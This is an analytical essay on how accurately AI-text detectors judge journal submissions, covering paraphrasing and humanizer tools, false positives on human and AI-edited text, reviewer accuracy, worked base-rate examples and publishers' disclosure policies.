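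Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, returned to the RoBERTa detector that OpenAI released for GPT-2. They used 92 passages of US government prose, each in three forms: the human original, a language model's rewrite in a deliberately stereotyped AI style, and versions of that rewrite produced by a humanizer, a paraphrasing tool made to help AI text pass as human writing.

The detector's AUROC on the AI-styled rewrites was 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.373 to 0.496). This is below chance, so it tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. Its AUROC rose to 0.661 on the humanized versions, so humanizing made the text easier for this detector to recognise, the opposite of what happened to the editorial's essays. Even so, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human originals, it flagged only about 20% of the humanized texts.

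These rewrites started from human text, whereas ChatGPT wrote the editorial's essays from scratch, which probably makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which two newer detectors caught 91–94% of text that models wrote from scratch, but only 15–31% of human text that a model rewrote. The 0.435 therefore doesn't show that the detector would do worse than chance on an ordinary chatbot essay from 2026.

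A newer program did much better on the same passages. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the AI-styled rewrites and 0.864 on the humanized versions. But at its default threshold of 50%, it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

Detectors can also miss AI text that nobody has paraphrased. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested two detectors on blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. The detectors caught almost all AI text written from a basic request, with few false positives on 495 human passages. But they missed much of the text in which a model imitated a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing. All the false positives came from Originality.ai, which had caught every paraphrased article in Liu and colleagues' test.

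### What paraphrasing does to the facts

Unlike Anderson and colleagues, the computer scientists who tested paraphrasing in 2023 checked whether paraphrases kept their meaning, and found that most stayed close to the original. In Sadasivan and colleagues' study, human raters gave about 70% of the texts that DIPPER had paraphrased repeatedly one of the top two scores for preserving content. But a paraphrase can keep the general meaning and still contain a wrong number, such as a dose or result in a medical paper.

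Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved the numbers, dates, names and quotations in 20 texts. Depending on the tool, 35–65% of the texts had at least one detail changed or dropped. The tools preserved quotations least well, and none kept more than 4 of 15 quoted passages word for word. Most of these passages were sample phrases or terms rather than reported speech, so rewording them did not always make the text false. The tools altered numbers or names in 11–58% of the texts that contained any.

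An openly available humanizer preserved the government passages more accurately. It kept at least 97% of the numbers and names but reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quotations, depending on the version.

These figures come from an automatic checker. In an audit, about one in six of the changes it flagged were not real changes. It also missed some real ones. In one text, advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" became "take it easy the day before", but the checker counted the number as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

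## What can a journal conclude from a detector score?

A flag makes it more likely that a language model wrote a manuscript, and a low score makes it less likely. The size of the change depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of submissions that are AI-written, which the editor rarely knows.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions and a language model wrote 100 of them. The editor uses a detector with 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity, the rates that the GPT-2 Output Detector reached on Gao and colleagues' abstracts. The detector flags 86 of the AI-written manuscripts and 54 of the 900 that people wrote. Now suppose that everyone who submitted AI text had paraphrased it first, and that sensitivity fell to 30%.

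| | No paraphrasing | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 86 | 30 |
| False flags | 54 | 54 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 36% |
| AI-written manuscripts missed | 14 | 70 |
| AI-written share of unflagged manuscripts | 1.6% | 7.6% |

A high score doesn't prove that a machine wrote a manuscript, because 54 authors who wrote their own text also get one, whether or not the machine-written texts are paraphrased. A low score reduces the chance that a machine wrote the text from 10% to 1.6% without paraphrasing, but only to 7.6% with it. The editor can't tell from the score whether anyone paraphrased, so a low score doesn't rule out machine writing.

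A flag multiplies the odds that a manuscript is AI-written by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. That ratio is 86/6, or about 14, without paraphrasing and 30/6, or 5, with it. The starting odds matter just as much. Without paraphrasing, 43% of flags would be right if AI wrote 5% of submissions, and 86% would be right if it wrote 30%.

The false positive rate is also an average over all authors. If the errors were random, an honest researcher who submitted ten papers would have a 46% chance of at least one false flag. But if they depend on writing style, the detector will repeatedly flag the same people.

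### Whom detectors wrongly flag

Liang and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that detectors mistook non-native writers' work for ChatGPT's significantly more often than they did native speakers' work, as Matsubara (2024) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) looked for the same bias in journal abstracts. Pratama took 72 abstracts published by 2021, half by authors in English-speaking countries and half by authors in countries where most people don't speak English. ChatGPT and Gemini each wrote a new abstract from every title and, separately, edited every original for clarity. Pratama then ran all the versions through GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a public website called DetectGPT.

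GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the originals, ZeroGPT 17% and DetectGPT 32%. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged only two more abstracts by native speakers than by non-native speakers, and DetectGPT only three more by non-native speakers. In each group, 44% of the originals were flagged by at least one of the three detectors. So on unedited text, Pratama did not find the consistent bias that Liang and colleagues had reported.

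After AI editing, however, GPTZero rated 18 of the 72 abstracts by non-native authors as 100% AI, compared with 8 of the 72 by native authors. Its average scores also differed (45% against 31%, *p* = 0.036). This is fairly weak evidence, because Pratama tested three detectors and the other two showed no significant difference. The chatbots may also have changed more of the non-native authors' sentences, in which case GPTZero's higher scores would reflect a real difference in how much AI wording the abstracts contained. Even then, an author who had asked only for help with English could receive a high score.

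Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) tested GPTZero on a larger sample of human text in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*. The detector gave 2.7% of 1,000 personal statements from before ChatGPT less than a 50% chance of being fully human-written. In the first application cycle after ChatGPT's launch, applicants who needed a visa got "human" probabilities about 9 percentage points lower than US citizens did, after adjustment for other factors. Some of these applicants may have used AI more, so the gap can't be attributed to bias alone. Spies and colleagues advise against using detectors on individual applications.

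### How much better are the newer detectors?

Independent tests support low false positive rates for some commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested three on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1% in every genre, and GPTZero and Originality.ai fewer than 2.5%. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text, the kind the editorial used, flagged between 31% and 78%. Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to maximise the gap between true and false positive rates on those same passages, which can set a weak detector's threshold at a level that produces many false positives. The passages included reviews, novels and résumés, but no journal articles.

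Epoch AI's test of the detector versions available in June 2026 included scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 165 human-written scientific passages, and Originality.ai flagged one. Each detector missed between 24% and 29% of the scientific style imitations.

Zero errors in 165 passages is still consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 2.2%, or slightly more because each author supplied five passages. If Pangram performed on the 1,000 submissions as it did on scientific text, it would flag 75 manuscripts correctly and at most about 20 falsely. At least 79% of its flags would then be right, a clear improvement on 61%. But it would miss 25 AI-written manuscripts, and their authors could evade it without a paraphrasing tool, using only a prompt with some writing samples.

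### When a person drafts and AI edits

These calculations classify every manuscript as either human-written or AI-written. Many now fit neither category because a researcher drafts the text and a chatbot edits it.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark for this case, the one that Wang and colleagues cited. They collected 1,800 human texts from news, fiction and the web. Four openly available models then wrote new texts on the same subjects, rewrote those texts and rewrote the human originals. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the untouched human texts, the two best detectors caught:

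| Origin of the text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| A model wrote it and then rewrote it | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model rewrote it | 30.8% | 15.1% |

A model produced the final wording in all three rows, but the detection rate was much lower when a person had written the original. Perrone and Romano attribute this partly to the source and partly to how much the models changed the text.

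The rates in the last row are 15 to 31 times the 1% rate for untouched text, though an editor who allows language editing might still welcome how low they are. Suppose that a chatbot had rewritten 300 of the 900 human-written submissions in this way. Fast-DetectGPT would flag 91 AI-written manuscripts, 92 edited ones and 6 untouched ones, so people would have written more than half of the flagged papers, even with a false positive rate of 1%. With Binoculars, people would have written about a third of the flagged papers.

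Commercial detectors may flag edited text far more often. In *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, Chemaya and Martin had GPT-3.5 edit 2,716 abstracts from *Management Science* and ran them through Originality.ai. When they asked GPT-3.5 only to correct the grammar, at least a quarter of the abstracts scored close to the maximum. For 24% of the abstracts, the grammar-corrected version scored as more AI-like than a version that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in "academic language". The detector could detect that GPT-3.5 had edited an abstract, but its score was a poor guide to how much help the author had asked for.

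In dermatology, *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) describes a study in which detectors rated 97–100% of the original letters as human but flagged 75–85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) defend that study in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, saying that this happened regardless of the authors' language background. Du and Koga object that a US affiliation is a poor indicator that someone is a native speaker, an objection that also applies to Pratama's grouping by country.

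The wording of a request to ChatGPT can determine the detector score. For *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, Matsubara (2025) wrote a letter to a journal and asked ChatGPT to fix only grave errors and keep his style. Five detectors scored the result 0% AI. When he asked ChatGPT to "edit" the letter, they scored it 89–100%. This was only one author's letter, but a researcher with poor English could easily type the second request and think of it as proofreading.

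Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, measured the steps in between. They took the introductions of 30 healthcare-simulation articles from before ChatGPT and had GPT-4o produce four further versions of each. The average AI scores were:

| Version | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 6.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
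| AI corrected spelling and punctuation | 20.2% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| AI edited for grammar, structure and readability | 43.1% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| AI wrote it from the author's points | 89.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
| AI wrote it from the title alone | 92.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The scores rise with the amount of AI wording, but they barely differ between an introduction that AI built from the researchers' own points and one it made up from a title. That difference would matter a great deal to an editor. The detectors also disagree. A score of about 45% from Phrasly is typical of heavy editing, while a similar score from Grammarly is typical of a text that AI wrote entirely.

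A journal that permits language editing therefore needs to know whether the authors did the research, checked what the chatbot wrote and declared its help, rather than whether AI wrote the text. A physiotherapist who ran a real trial and had ChatGPT edit the paper could get a score close to 100%, while someone who invented a trial and paraphrased the text could get a score close to zero.

### What human readers add

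Cheng and colleagues also asked five healthcare-simulation researchers to assign introductions to the five categories. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The task was harder than an editor's because it included detecting edits as small as a corrected comma. But the readers also did badly at the extremes. When they labelled a human original as either fully human or fully AI, they chose AI in 13 of 18 cases, and they called the fully AI texts human in 10 of 13.

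The urology study *Confidence without consensus?* gave eight urologists, seven of them still in training, an easier task with only two possible answers, human or AI. The study used 15 published abstracts and 45 that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had written from the same papers. The urologists recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the AI ones, but only 40% of Claude's. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than less confident ones, and the urologists agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so an editor couldn't have improved the result by trusting the most confident reviewer or taking a vote.

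The same odds calculation shows that such a suspicion is weak evidence. The urologists judged 49.3% of AI abstracts and 37.6% of human ones to be AI-written, a ratio of 1.3. If 10% of submissions are AI-written, a urologist's suspicion would raise the chance that a given abstract is AI-written to about 13%.

Familiarity with chatbots may help people recognise AI text more than medical expertise does. In a test reported by eSchool News (2025), five people skilled in both generative AI and language analysis competed with five detectors, and Pangram was the only detector to beat all five people. The two professors in Liu and colleagues' test also did well, though they read full introductions and discussions. Having more material to check also seems to help. In the 2023 study *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, four of 13 specialists recognised the ChatGPT abstract on a less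 familiar topic, and nine did after also seeing the introduction and references.

### The editorial's proposals and today's rules

Anderson and colleagues wanted journals to keep manual checks by topic experts. The evidence supports this if the experts check substance, such as whether the references exist and the results fit the methods. It gives little support for asking them whether the prose sounds machine-written.

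They also suggested a checkbox to remind editors that a third-party tool might have generated the text. It would take almost no effort to add, but Cheng's readers and the urologists had a stronger reminder because they already knew they were looking for AI text, and most of them still failed to identify it. A box confirming that someone had looked up the references would at least prompt a check that can succeed.

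The editorial described two options for authors, an explicit ban on AI text or simple transparency about its use. Under a ban, it would again matter whether AI worded a manuscript. But a journal would have to enforce the ban with the detectors described above, which miss some paraphrased text and flag some grammar corrections. The ban would also take away help that non-native authors have good reason to want.

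BMJ accepts AI-assisted content if authors name the technology and explain why and how they used it, and it may reject work with an inadequate declaration (*AI use*). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals in January 2026. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE tells editors to ask authors about AI use, says that spelling and grammar correction is generally acceptable, and warns that authors may not answer truthfully. Elsevier also requires a disclosure statement (*Generative AI policies for journals*). The Royal Society may retract an article if undeclared use is discovered later (*Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*).

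Disclosure policies depend on authors reporting their AI use, and few do. Two research letters found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed it in submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), which notes that these figures probably understate real use. The BMJ analysis, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, covered 25,114 manuscripts at 49 journals, so a small sample doesn't explain its low rate. Disclosure may be rare partly because researchers disagree about which uses to report. In Chemaya and Martin's survey of 271 academics, mostly economists, 22% thought authors should report using ChatGPT to fix grammar and 52% thought they should report using it to rewrite text.

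The editorial's last idea was to put articles behind a free login so that AI companies couldn't scrape them, though Anderson and colleagues conceded that this might conflict with open science. A login might protect publishers' content, but it wouldn't help an editor judge a submission, and a chatbot can write a plausible abstract from a title alone.

### Should journals screen submissions?

BMJ reserves the right to use screening tools "on a systematic or case by case basis", before or after publication, but its policy doesn't specify a detector or threshold. It is unclear how many large publishers routinely run detectors on submissions in 2026.

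The case for screening is that the alternatives are worse. Few authors disclose AI use, and most specialist readers do little better than chance at identifying AI text. If the AI text hasn't been paraphrased, even the old detector in the worked example narrows 1,000 manuscripts to 140, and the best commercial detectors would produce a shorter and more accurate list. An editor could spend the time saved checking the flagged papers' references and asking for their data.

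The case against screening is strongest where a flag alone can have consequences. BCPHR, a small public-health journal, says in its *AI Use Policy* that it will desk-reject papers with substantial undisclosed AI text and not allow resubmission. If an editor there relied on a score, a false flag could end an honest author's submission. A low score may also reassure an editor who would otherwise have looked harder. ICMJE tells editors not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors agree, which probably rules out many free web detectors.

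On balance, a score can justify a closer look or a question to the authors, but not a rejection. A journal that runs several detectors would be mistaken to act on a single flag, because 44% of genuine abstracts were flagged by at least one of Pratama's three detectors. Only 4% were flagged by at least two.

A journal that screens submissions can first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate and set the detector's threshold to match, as Jabarian and Imas propose. It can then test the detector on papers it published before ChatGPT. If the detector flagged none of 300 such papers, the true false positive rate for that kind of writing would probably be below about 1.2%. The editors could then have a chatbot correct the grammar in the same papers and run the detector again, to see how many authors they would be accusing for using help that the journal allows.
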